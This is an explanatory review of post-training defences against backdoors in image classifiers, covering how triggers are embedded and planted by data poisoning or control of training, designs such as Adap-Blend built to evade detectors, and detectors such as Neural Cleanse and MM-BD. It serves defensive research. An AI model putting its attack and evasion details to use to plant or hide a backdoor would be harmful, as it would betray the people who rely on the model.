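# Defences against neural network backdoors that do not depend on how the backdoor was inserted

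## What is a backdoor, and what must a defence know about it?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a secret signal, the trigger. On every other input the network works as its user expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers have studied backdoors mostly in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker usually wants the trigger to make the classifier choose one particular class.

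Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early and much-copied example in *BadNets*. They trained a network to find American traffic signs in pictures from a car's camera and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign pictures to the training set, with a yellow square about the size of a sticky note pasted onto each sign, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures, a gap too small to alarm anyone checking the model. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

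Here the yellow square is the trigger. Stop signs are the source class, the true class of the images that carry the trigger. Speed-limit signs are the target class, which the attacker wants the network to output. A one-to-one attack has one source class and one target class. An attack can also have several source classes, and researchers call it all-to-one if every class except the target is a source.

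A network computes its answer layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned weights, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function to get its activation. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Anyone who has the model can run it on any input and read the activations and logits.

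Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, carefully computed change that makes a clean network err. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, distinguish the two by noting that an adversarial change fits one image and fails on others, and that it needs no tampering with the model. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that "universal" adversarial changes, which work on many images, amount to a natural backdoor that nobody planted. So finding an input change that behaves like a trigger does not prove that there was an attacker.

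### Putting a trigger into an image

An embedding function is the operation that puts a trigger into an input. Write x for a clean image, taken as an array of pixel values, and x′ for the same image with the trigger in it. The simplest embedding function adds a fixed pattern v:

x′ = x + v

The attacker clips any pixel value that leaves the permitted range to the nearest limit. The usual test case is the chessboard, a pattern that covers the whole image and changes pixel values very slightly. Li and colleagues set the change at 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people do not notice. Additive patterns can also be local. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) uses the chessboard alongside an L-shape that shifts only the pixels it covers, by 50 steps.

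The yellow square works differently, because it replaces what was there:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·u

The mask m is 1 where the patch u goes and 0 everywhere else, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Blending puts a factor α, between 0 and 1, in front of the mask, so that the original shows through:

x′ = (1 − αm)·x + αm·u

An attacker can blend a trigger pattern into an image by giving the pattern weight α and the original image weight 1 − α. With α = 0.15, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 40 becomes 0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × 40 = 176. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced this attack with a Hello Kitty cartoon spread over the whole picture. On a face-recognition network, 115 poisoned images in a dataset of around 600,000 were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time.

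A trigger need not bring in any new content at all. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image slightly:

x′ = W(x, M)

WaNet warps an image with a function W and a warping field M. For each pixel of the new image, M specifies where in the old image W fetches the colour. WaNet makes M by drawing random shifts on a coarse 4 × 4 grid, scaling them down and interpolating smoothly between them. When people tried to tell altered pictures from genuine ones, they made mistakes on 28% of the images with WaNet and on fewer than 8% with the four older kinds of trigger in the same test.

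All of these triggers follow one recipe for every image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, instead train a second network, g, that looks at each image and draws a pattern for it:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·g(x)

They also train the classifier to ignore a pattern that belongs to a different image. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, an image's own pattern triggered the backdoor 99.3% of the time. When an image carried another image's pattern, the classifier still gave the true class 88.2% of the time.

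Even a fixed trigger can change different images by different amounts. A white patch changes a dark corner much more than a bright one, and a warp leaves an evenly coloured sky unchanged. Among the fixed triggers above, only an additive pattern makes the same change to every image, apart from clipping. A defence that searches for one common change to the pixels therefore relies on an assumption about the embedding function.

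### Getting the backdoor into the model

The insertion route is separate from the trigger. In the stop-sign example, the attacker poisons the training data by stamping the trigger on some images and falsely labelling them as the target class. The model then learns to associate the trigger with that class. The weakness of this route is that a person who looks at the data can see a stop sign labelled as a speed limit.

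The clean-label attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so mislabelled images no longer reveal the attack. Adding the trigger alone usually fails, because the network can classify these images by their ordinary features without learning the trigger. Even at a 25% poisoning rate, attack success passed 50% for only one class. The attack therefore first distorts the images just enough to make them hard to classify, so the network relies on the trigger as an easier cue.

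An attacker can also mix true and false labels among the poisoned images. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed an attack called Adap-Blend to evade defences that look for poisoned images as a separate cluster in the network's internal representation. The attack cuts the trigger picture into 16 pieces, blends a random half of them into each poisoned image at reduced strength, and leaves half of those images with their true labels. To activate the backdoor, the attacker blends in the whole picture at full strength. This method stops the network from relying on a single overwhelming trigger signal, but it makes the attack less reliable. On CIFAR-10 it worked 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for plain blending.

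An attacker who controls training can do more than supply bad data. WaNet and the input-aware attack are both designed for such an attacker, for instance a contractor who trains the model and delivers it finished. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, also list malicious code as a way to insert a backdoor. Other attackers edit the weights of a finished model directly. An attacker may also change the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. Gu and colleagues ruled this out in their threat model because the user normally specifies the architecture, but *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) studies it and builds its attack around triggers generated for each input.

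The standard attacks look like this when one sets trigger and route side by side:

| Attack | Trigger | Usual insertion route |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch pasted over a small area | Poisoned data, false labels |
| Blended | Picture mixed faintly into the whole image | Poisoned data, false labels |
| Chessboard | Faint additive pattern over the whole image | Poisoned data, false labels |
| WaNet | Slight, smooth warp | Control of training |
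| Input-aware | Pattern generated for each image | Control of training |
| Clean-label | Small pattern on target-class images made hard to classify | Poisoned data, true labels |
| Adap-Blend | Blended picture, planted in weakened fragments | Poisoned data, false and true labels |

The triggers in the table differ much more than the insertion routes do. None of the seven attacks edits weights by hand or changes the architecture.

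### The defender's position

A post-training defence starts from a finished model. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the defender does not know whether there was an attack and knows nothing about the trigger. The defender also has no access to the training data, either because the vendor keeps them private or because the system is old and nobody has them any more. Finally, the defender has no clean model for the same task to compare with. This last assumption is reasonable because a defender who had such a model could use it instead of the suspect one.

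The defender may have a clean set, which is a small collection of correctly labelled inputs without triggers. Li and colleagues, for example, allow ten images per class on CIFAR-10, where the training set has 5,000 per class. That is too few to train a good classifier, but enough to observe how the suspect model behaves on normal inputs. Some detectors need no clean images.

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training. They regard this as a worst case for the defender, because the attack has already succeeded when the defence begins, and they think the field neglects earlier and more effective points to intervene. This is a fair criticism of the field's priorities, but someone who has downloaded a trained model and must decide whether to use it can't intervene earlier.

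Such a defender faces up to three tasks. Detection means determining whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which class is the target. A detector's score has two parts, the share of backdoored models it catches and the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Repair means changing the model so that the backdoor stops working, while keeping its accuracy on normal inputs. Repair matters because rejecting a suspect model is not always practical, since the task may be unusual and no replacement available. The third task is to flag triggered inputs while the model is in use, which can protect the user before a repair is ready or instead of one.

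### Independence from what?

A defence that assumes the wrong kind of trigger can fail badly. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small patch that makes the model classify images from every other class as one target class. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 models with all-to-one backdoors, it detected 96.7% of those with a BadNets patch but only 36.7% of those whose trigger was an additive change to a single pixel. It wrongly flagged 43.3% of clean models, a higher rate than for the models with the single-pixel trigger.

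Running one detector for each embedding function would not solve this. Li and colleagues observe that an attacker who can freely alter a digital image has infinitely many operations to choose from. Even running many detectors would take a lot of resources and still miss some embedding functions. Researchers are therefore interested in universal defences, which assume nothing about the embedding function.

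Li and colleagues use the word "universal" in this sense, which does not specify how the backdoor was inserted. A post-training defence examines only the finished model, but it may still depend on the insertion route, because every such defence relies on some trace that the backdoor leaves in the network, and that trace may come from the route. Wang, Xiang and colleagues explain the trace they look for as the result of the network overfitting to a pattern repeated throughout training. Writing a backdoor directly into the weights involves no such repetition, so whether the same trace appears has to be tested.

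Papers that claim universality mostly test it against different embedding functions. Li and colleagues use a patch, a chessboard, a blend and a warp, but plant all four by poisoning data with false labels, even though the warp's inventors had planted it by controlling training. Wang, Xiang and colleagues also test clean-label poisoning and attackers who control training, but mention edited weights only in a footnote. In the wider literature, Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against attacks with false labels, and that most evaluations used simple, visible patches. For much of the field, then, even independence from the embedding function is an assumption, and independence from the insertion route is almost untested.

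### Measuring success

Three numbers describe how a backdoor affects a model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues count only inputs from other classes, because with ten equally common classes, a model that classified every triggered input correctly would otherwise have an ASR of 10%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Recovered accuracy, which some papers call PACC, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class.

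It may seem that ASR and clean accuracy should be enough. An invented case shows why they are not. Take a ten-class model with a backdoor, and test it on 1,000 clean images, 100 from each class, and on 900 triggered images from the nine classes other than the target. Three repairs give these results:

| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98% | 92% | 1% |
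| Repair A | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Repair B | 3% | 91% | 35% |
| Repair C | 4% | 90% | 84% |

Repair A has the best ASR, but the model now gives the same non-target answer to every input. Its clean accuracy reveals this. On ASR and clean accuracy together, repair B looks slightly better than repair C. But B classifies only 315 of the 900 triggered images correctly. It assigns 27 to the target class and 558 to other wrong classes, so the trigger rarely produces the attacker's chosen answer but still causes most images to be misclassified. In the traffic example, a stop sign with a sticker might now be classified as a warning sign, and the car would still not stop. Wang, Xiang and colleagues therefore define the goal of repair as returning a triggered input to its original class. Of the three metrics, only recovered accuracy measures this.

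Recovered accuracy has a ceiling below 100%, because a trigger can hide or distort part of the image. When Gu and colleagues tested their network with no backdoor on signs carrying the yellow square, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A repaired model that classified 80% of those signs correctly would therefore have almost no room to improve.

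## What do backdoored networks have in common?

A defender who knows nothing about the trigger can still examine what a backdoor does to the network. Researchers have proposed four signs of a backdoor: unusually large margins for the target class, unusually strong activations, a shift in internal features that all triggered inputs share, and a sharply curved loss. Overfitting to the trigger would explain the first three. The evidence on curvature is contradictory.

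### Overfitting to a repeated pattern

A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, whereas ordinary images of one class vary a great deal. A bird class contains many species, from different angles and in different light, so no single cue identifies a bird. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the trigger's consistency lets a network learn it from few examples and also leads to overfitting. A stop sign with a yellow square on it still has all the other features of a stop sign, so the network has to learn a response to the square that outweighs them. Because the square recurs with the same label throughout training, this response becomes disproportionately strong compared with what the network learns about ordinary features.

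The overfitting should raise the target class's logit and lower the others. Both effects widen the target's margin, which is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one clean and one with a single-pixel backdoor whose target class was "deer". For each classifier, they searched for an input that made the deer logit as high as possible. The search objective did not include the other logits, yet they ended up much lower in the backdoored classifier than in the clean one. The example covers only one pair of networks, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

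Write g_c(x) for the logit of class c on input x, and t for the target class. The prediction is that for every other class c:

max over x of [g_t(x) − max_{k≠t} g_k(x)] ≫ max over x of [g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x)]

The left side is the largest margin the target class can reach on any permitted input, and the right side is the same quantity for class c. Permitted inputs include pixel arrays that don't look like anything, so a defender can test the prediction without the trigger or any clean images. The MM-BD detector is based on this test.

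### Why the trigger must contribute at least 2τ

Wang, Xiang and colleagues back the prediction with a short derivation for the simplest possible classifier, a linear one. Each class has a list of weights w_c, one for every pixel value, and its logit is the weighted sum of the pixels:

g_c(x) = w_c·x

Suppose that after training the network gives every training image its assigned label with a margin of at least τ. Take a clean image x_s from source class s. The attacker adds the pattern v to it and labels the result t. Since the poisoned image carries the label t, the target's logit must beat the source's by at least τ:

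w_t·(x_s + v) − w_s·(x_s + v) ≥ τ

The clean image carries the label s, so there the source must win by at least τ:

w_s·x_s − w_t·x_s ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels every term that contains x_s:

w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ

The left side is now the amount the trigger adds to the target logit's lead over the source logit. Suppose τ is 3. On a clean stop sign, the stop-sign logit is at least 3 higher than the speed-limit logit. With the trigger added, the speed-limit logit must be at least 3 higher instead. The trigger must therefore shift the difference between them by at least 6, with 3 to cancel the original lead and 3 to create the new one.

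Part of this argument holds even if the network is not linear. In any network, and with any embedding function, moving an image from a lead of at least τ for the source class to a lead of at least τ for the target class requires shifting the target's lead over the source by at least 2τ. The linear model adds the claim that this shift depends only on v, so it is the same for other inputs. For example, adding v to an image that already belongs to the target class increases the target's lead over the source from at least τ to at least 3τ. In a deep network, a trigger's effect depends on the image around it, so this further increase is not guaranteed.

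Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, extend the bound to deep networks with a first-order approximation, which treats the network as linear near x_s. They find that the slope of the target-minus-source difference in the direction of the trigger, multiplied by the trigger's size, exceeds 2τ. The approximation is good only for small changes and still assumes an additive trigger, whereas a pasted patch is neither small nor additive.

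The derivation also compares lower bounds, whereas the prediction is about maximum margins. Training guarantees each ordinary class a margin of at least τ on its own images, and the trigger contributes at least 2τ to the target class, but neither bound limits how high a margin can go. An ordinary class could reach 5τ on some strange input while the target class peaks at 3τ, without contradicting the derivation. In a one-to-one attack, the bound covers only the target's lead over the source class, while a margin requires a lead over all the other classes. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect large margins for the target class, but the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

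The clearest experiment is a toy example in which each input is just two numbers, so one can plot the margin at every possible input. Wang, Xiang and colleagues drew three classes from mixtures of many small clusters, to imitate the variety within natural classes, and took 500 training points from each. They made two poisoned versions of the dataset, one with 10 poisoned points and one with 100, both with class 3 as the target, and trained a small network on each. Both networks classified about 91% of clean test points correctly. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100.

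In both networks, the margin of class 3 rose to an abnormally high peak, far above those of the other two classes, and the peak stood out more with 100 poisoned points. An attacker who adds more poison to make a backdoor more reliable therefore also makes it easier to detect.

If overfitting is the cause, training that limits overfitting should weaken the sign. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested this with differentially private training, which caps the influence of each training example and adds noise. The five CIFAR-10 networks averaged only 58% clean accuracy, though the backdoor still worked 88% of the time. Margins shrank for every class, as the overfitting account predicts, but the target class still stood out in all five networks. They argue that a trigger that still overrides the ordinary features must produce an outsized response. A backdoor that had stopped working might well leave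 no sign, but it would also be harmless.

### Strong activations

The cause of an abnormal logit lies inside the network. Most image classifiers use units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so the unit can respond very strongly to one pattern if training rewards doing so.

In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for such responses in a clean CIFAR-10 network and in networks backdoored by eleven attacks, including BadNets, WaNet, the input-aware attack and Adap-Blend. They used Shap, which estimates how much each unit contributes to an output, to find the 1% of units in each network's twelfth layer that mattered most for triggered inputs. They then recorded these units' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs.

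The two groups of inputs separated clearly in the backdoored networks, and the activations were much larger on the triggered inputs. The clean network had no trigger, so Cheng and colleagues stamped the BadNets patch on its inputs. The two groups were indistinguishable in that network.

The choice of units alone is unlikely to have produced the gap, at least for a patch trigger. Picking the units that matter most for triggered inputs favours units that respond to the trigger, but the same procedure produced no gap in the clean control network. A defender cannot repeat the measurement because it requires triggered inputs. It also covers only a small share of the units in one layer, so it does not establish that triggers raise activations throughout a network.

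Adap-Blend was designed to reduce the separation between clean and triggered inputs across a layer as a whole. Cheng and colleagues agree that it does, but they still found a clear separation in individual units. They also point out that some units serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification. Such a unit looks normal on clean images and can be identified only by how strongly it fires when the trigger is present.

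### A common shift behind different triggers

An explanation based on repetition seems to fail when the trigger changes each image differently. The input-aware attack generates a new pattern for each image. WaNet applies the same warp to every image and BadNets adds the same patch, but the pixel changes still depend on the image.

Li and colleagues answer that the repetition can be in the network's internal features rather than in the pixels. To send all triggered inputs to the target class, the network must detect something they share. So however much the changes differ at the input, they must produce a similar change in the features of some internal layer. If the network overfits to that shared change, the change in features should be large, even when the change to the pixels is too faint to see.

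To test this, they compared a clean network with networks whose triggers were a patch, a blended picture, a warp and a chessboard. For each class, they searched for a small change to each clean image that would push it into that class while shifting the internal features of all the images by a common amount. Their CEPA detector uses the same method. In the patch, blend and warp networks, the true target class stood out at both layers they examined, the fifth and the thirteenth, because its shift was larger and varied less from image to image than those of other classes. In the chessboard network, the target class stood out clearly only at the fifth layer. No class stood out in the clean network.

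The pixel changes were much less informative. Li and colleagues measured how similar they were across images for the patch and the chessboard, and the similarity did not single out the target class for either trigger. One network per trigger, all with the same target class, is weak evidence for a general claim, but the margin experiments also support it. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained ten networks with each attack, the target class's maximum margin was abnormal in all ten WaNet networks and in eight of the ten input-aware ones. The attacker controls training in both attacks, so the sign is not limited to backdoors inserted only by poisoning data.

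### Sharp minima

The fourth proposed sign concerns the weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and ends near a minimum. The minimum is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. The usual measure of sharpness is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. λ_max is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most.

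Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, claim that backdoored networks end up in sharper minima than clean ones because they have to fit both clean and poisoned data. For eight CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different backdoor, they measured λ_max (the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian) between about 514 and 718. They also followed four attacks through training and found that curvature diverged from the clean network's as attack success and clean accuracy approached their final levels. The idea had appeared as a conjecture in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), and it has inspired repairs that seek flatter minima.

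Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements. It concerns an upper bound on curvature across the whole range of weights, and a higher upper bound does not show that the loss curves more sharply at the point where training stops. The proof also uses a loss that includes triggered images with their true labels. A network with a working backdoor mislabels those images, so it is not at a minimum of that loss.

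By contrast, *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that the loss surface of backdoored networks was usually flat on clean data. For several attacks with a fixed trigger, it was even flatter on triggered data. WaNet was the exception, with a λ_max of 176 on clean data. *BackdoorBench* classes this as very sharp, but all eight of Karim and colleagues' values are far higher.

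The two sources also conflict on what repair does. Karim and colleagues report that a pruning method called ANP reduced λ_max from several hundred to below 12 on four attacks. *BackdoorBench* lists ANP among the defences that made the loss surface sharper. Differences in training and in the data used for the measurement may account for some of this, but defenders cannot yet rely on sharpness as a sign of a backdoor when two laboratories report opposite results. A repair that seeks flat minima may still work, but its success would not show that sharpness marks a backdoor.

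### A trigger that barely raises activations

The chessboard pattern is the hardest case for the activation sign. Wang, Xiang and colleagues used a version that brightens every second pixel by 3 steps out of 255. To compare it with a BadNets patch, they computed two sets of activation ceilings for the units in the first convolutional layer. One set was just high enough for clean images to keep their correct class, and the other was just high enough for triggered images to reach the target class. With the patch, some units needed a far higher ceiling for triggered images than for clean ones, but the two sets were much closer together with the chessboard.

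Their explanation is that the network detects the chessboard through many units, each of which changes only a little. This makes the backdoor hard to see in the activations but not in the logits. As a hypothetical example, if all units have the same weight, ten that each rise by 2 add as much to the target logit as a thousand that each rise by 0.02. An increase of 2 may take a unit well outside its normal range, but an increase of 0.02 is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between images.

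The same addition happens at the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and the chessboard brightens half of them by 3 steps, adding 1,536 steps in each colour channel. The single-pixel trigger in the same experiments adds 75. The chessboard is fainter at each pixel but about twenty times larger in total, which gives the network a large signal to detect.

Large margins and strong activations are separate signs of a backdoor, so a defence that relies on one may work where a defence that relies on the other fails. Capping activations largely fails against chessboard backdoors, yet the target class's margin was still abnormal in 27 of 30 CIFAR-10 networks with an all-to-one chessboard backdoor. The margin sign can also be absent, and it appeared in only 6 of 10 such networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

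### Large margins without an attacker

Clean networks can also overfit. If one class has many more training images than the rest, the network becomes overconfident about that class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained clean networks on a subset of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images for every class except trucks, which had more. Severe imbalance made the truck class look like the target of a backdoor, but moderate imbalance did not.

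Class imbalance can also produce an extreme margin, and poisoning creates some imbalance by adding images to the target class, so imbalance might explain the backdoor results. To rule this out, one experiment used a poisoned training set with exactly 4,000 images per class, including the poisoned ones. The target class's margin was still so extreme that the estimated probability of such a result without a backdoor was 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Imbalance is therefore not what produces the extreme margin in a backdoored network.

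A defender with some clean images can distinguish class imbalance from a backdoor by measuring the network's accuracy on them. According to Wang, Miller and Kesidis, imbalance reduces accuracy on clean inputs, while a backdoor must leave it intact or nobody will use the model. In their CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy was 93.2% with balanced training data and 73.4% when the largest class had a hundred times as many images as the smallest. With a ratio of ten, it was still 87.8%, which a buyer might accept.

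They say the same of training for too long, but their figures support this less clearly. When they extended training from 200 to 1,000 passes on the heavily unbalanced data, overall accuracy rose slightly, to 75.1%, while accuracy on the two rarest classes fell. A defender would have to check accuracy class by class to notice the drop.

Accuracy does not distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one that someone has deliberately trained to have a large margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained such a clean network by rewarding a high maximum margin for a single class. It classified 91.4% of test images correctly, and their detector flagged it with near certainty. They consider such training unlikely unless an insider wants to confuse the detector. The example shows that a large margin is evidence of unusual training, and that a backdoor is only the most likely reason for it.

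Intrinsic backdoors, which nobody planted, are harder to dismiss. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trace them to classes whose ordinary images share some feature very consistently. The network can overfit to that feature just as it would to a trigger, and adding the feature to an image of another class then changes the prediction. The overfitting and the vulnerability are both real, and none of the signs above can show that no attacker caused them.

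Intrinsic backdoors are known to occur in networks that classify point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested the margin sign on ten clean and ten attacked networks of this kind. The test detected seven of the attacked networks and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones. The same test made no mistakes on twenty networks that recognise spoken commands. The researchers suggest that intrinsic backdoors may explain the difference, and they consider how to rule them out in general an open problem.

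## How can a backdoor be detected without guessing its trigger?

The most direct way to find a backdoor in a finished model is to search for its trigger, a method researchers call trigger inversion. Most versions descend from Neural Cleanse, which treats a trigger as a shortcut to the backdoor's target class. Making a model call a picture of a ship a truck normally takes a large change, and a picture of a frog needs a different one. If "truck" is the target class, the same small patch works on both pictures. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore look for the smallest patch that makes the model choose each class, and check whether the patch for one class is suspiciously small.

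### Searching for the smallest patch

For each class c, Neural Cleanse takes a set of clean images and optimises a mask m and a pattern u in the patch formula, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·u. The mask's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the formula also covers blending. The search minimises

loss(c, x′) + λ·|m|

The loss is low when the model assigns the altered images to class c. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels that the patch replaces. The search keeps adjusting the weight λ to shrink the patch while the model still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to class c.

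This gives one patch size per class. Neural Cleanse finds the median size and each class's distance from it, then divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median distance to get the class's anomaly index. It flags a class if the index is above 2 and the patch is smaller than the median. Suppose the median size is 61 pixels and the median distance is 5.5. A class with a 12-pixel patch has an index of 49 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 6.0, so Neural Cleanse flags it. A class with a 50-pixel patch has an index of about 1.3, which is below the threshold.

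Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. In the four models with BadNets patches, the recovered patch was also in the same place as the attacker's. But a recovered patch can set off the same backdoor without resembling the attacker's. In two face-recognition models with larger triggers, the search found one that was in a different part of the image and less than a sixth of the size of the original.

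The method works only if the attacker's trigger behaves like a small patch. On traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, the outlier test failed when the trigger was larger than 14 × 14, because the trigger was no longer small compared with the patches that ordinary classes needed. Other embedding functions cause a more basic problem. For example, no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce a warp, because a warp moves colours that are already in the image.

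In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) measured how often the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovers work on new images. The rate was 92.4% for a patch backdoor, 61.9% for WaNet and 55.8% for BppAttack, whose trigger reduces the precision of pixel values.

### Testing the margins

MM-BD detects a backdoor from the abnormally large margin that overfitting gives the target class. It needs only the model and does not look for a trigger.

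For each class c, the detector starts from an image of random pixel values. It finds the small change to the pixels that would raise the class's margin fastest, makes that change, and resets any out-of-range pixel to the nearest permitted value. It repeats these steps until the margin almost stops growing. This procedure, gradient ascent, can stop at a local maximum below the highest one, so Wang, Xiang and colleagues run it from 30 random starts and keep the highest margin, r_c.

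Each of the K classes has one such value. The detector sets aside the largest, r_max, and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the rest. This null distribution describes how margins should vary among classes without a backdoor. If r_max were included and came from a real target class, it would stretch the curve and make that class look less unusual.

Write H0(r_max) for the share of the null distribution that lies below r_max. The p-value is

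p = 1 − H0(r_max)^(K−1)

The exponent is needed because the largest of several margins tends to be high even without a backdoor. If K − 1 margins come independently from the null distribution, H0(r_max)^(K−1) is the probability that all of them stay below r_max. So p is the probability that at least one ordinary class would reach r_max. When p is below 0.05, the detector reports a backdoor and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

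In a model with ten classes, if r_max exceeds 99% of the null distribution, then p = 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.087, and the detector does not report a backdoor. If r_max exceeds 99.5%, p is about 0.044 and the detector reports one. With 100 classes, the same 99.5% would give a p-value of about 0.39, because one class in a hundred could easily reach that margin by chance.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 with five triggers, each in a one-to-one and an all-to-one version, and trained 30 models for each of the ten attacks. MM-BD detected between 76.7% and 100% of the models, depending on the attack. It did better on all-to-one attacks, where the lowest rate was 90%. Checking a model took 27 seconds on one graphics card, compared with about 308 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

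MM-BD wrongly flagged 4 of 30 clean models (13.3%), although a threshold of 0.05 should produce false alarms in only 5% of cases. The researchers attribute the excess to the null distribution, which on CIFAR-10 is estimated from only nine values. On CIFAR-100 it is estimated from 99, and all 30 clean models passed. Across all their CIFAR-10 models, lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms and cut the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. That may be a good trade, but a defender who has no clean models to test on cannot tell how low to set the threshold to avoid false alarms.

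### Detectors that assume a trigger

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) sorts post-training detectors into four groups: trigger inversion, stimulation of individual neurons, classifiers trained on example models, and tests for statistical anomalies. Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared MM-BD with detectors from the other three groups.

PT-RED reverse-engineers triggers as Neural Cleanse does, but searches for a small additive pattern. ABS stimulates units inside the network and looks for a few units that can push the output to one class. META trains many small networks, some with known backdoors and some without, then trains a classifier to distinguish them. The table gives the results for all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10. A detection counts only if the detector also identifies the right target class.

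| Detector | Triggers it assumes | Clean models passed | BadNets patch | Single-colour patch | Blended patch | Additive single pixel | Additive chessboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Small patch | 56.7% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 100% |
| ABS | Patch or blend | 93.3% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| META | Types in its training pool | 73.3% | 83.3% | 30.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% | 60.0% |
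| PT-RED | Small additive pattern | 76.7% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 63.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| MM-BD | None | 86.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

Each of the older detectors does well mainly on the triggers it was designed for. PT-RED is the clearest case, with near-perfect results on both additive triggers and very poor ones on both solid patches. But Neural Cleanse caught every chessboard backdoor, although a chessboard is nothing like a small patch, and missed most blended patches, although its formula covers them. Knowing a detector's assumption is therefore not enough to predict exactly what it will miss.

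The comparison was fair to the older methods in one respect, because Wang, Xiang and colleagues picked the best threshold for each of them and kept their own fixed. But detection rates mean little without the false alarm rates that go with them. In this experiment, Neural Cleanse also caught 93.3% of one-to-one BadNets backdoors, but it raised the many false alarms shown in the table. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) gives figures, mostly taken from an earlier paper, for false alarm rates of at most 5%. Under that limit, Neural Cleanse caught only 7% of one-to-one patch backdoors on CIFAR-10. The networks also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

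Combining detectors that each cover one kind of trigger can still leave other kinds uncovered. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) divides triggers into visible objects that look natural in the scene, such as a tennis ball beside a dog, and additive patterns too faint to see. It introduces a detector for the first kind and presents it, together with an existing detector for the second, as a complete solution for triggers that escape human notice. WaNet, published the next year, uses a warp that escapes notice but is neither an object nor an additive pattern. Running PT-RED and ABS together is a similar attempt to cover several kinds of trigger.

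### Where MM-BD misses backdoors

The weakest results for MM-BD came from clean-label attacks, which leave the labels of the poisoned images correct. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models at each of four poisoning rates:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11.3% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65.1% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94.1% | 10 of 10 |

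The first row is less worrying than the second, because at a poisoning rate of 0.4% the trigger hardly worked and there was little to detect. In the second row, the backdoor worked two times in three, which makes it useful to an attacker, and MM-BD missed it in four models out of ten. The researchers claim the margin sign only for attacks with a sufficiently high success rate.

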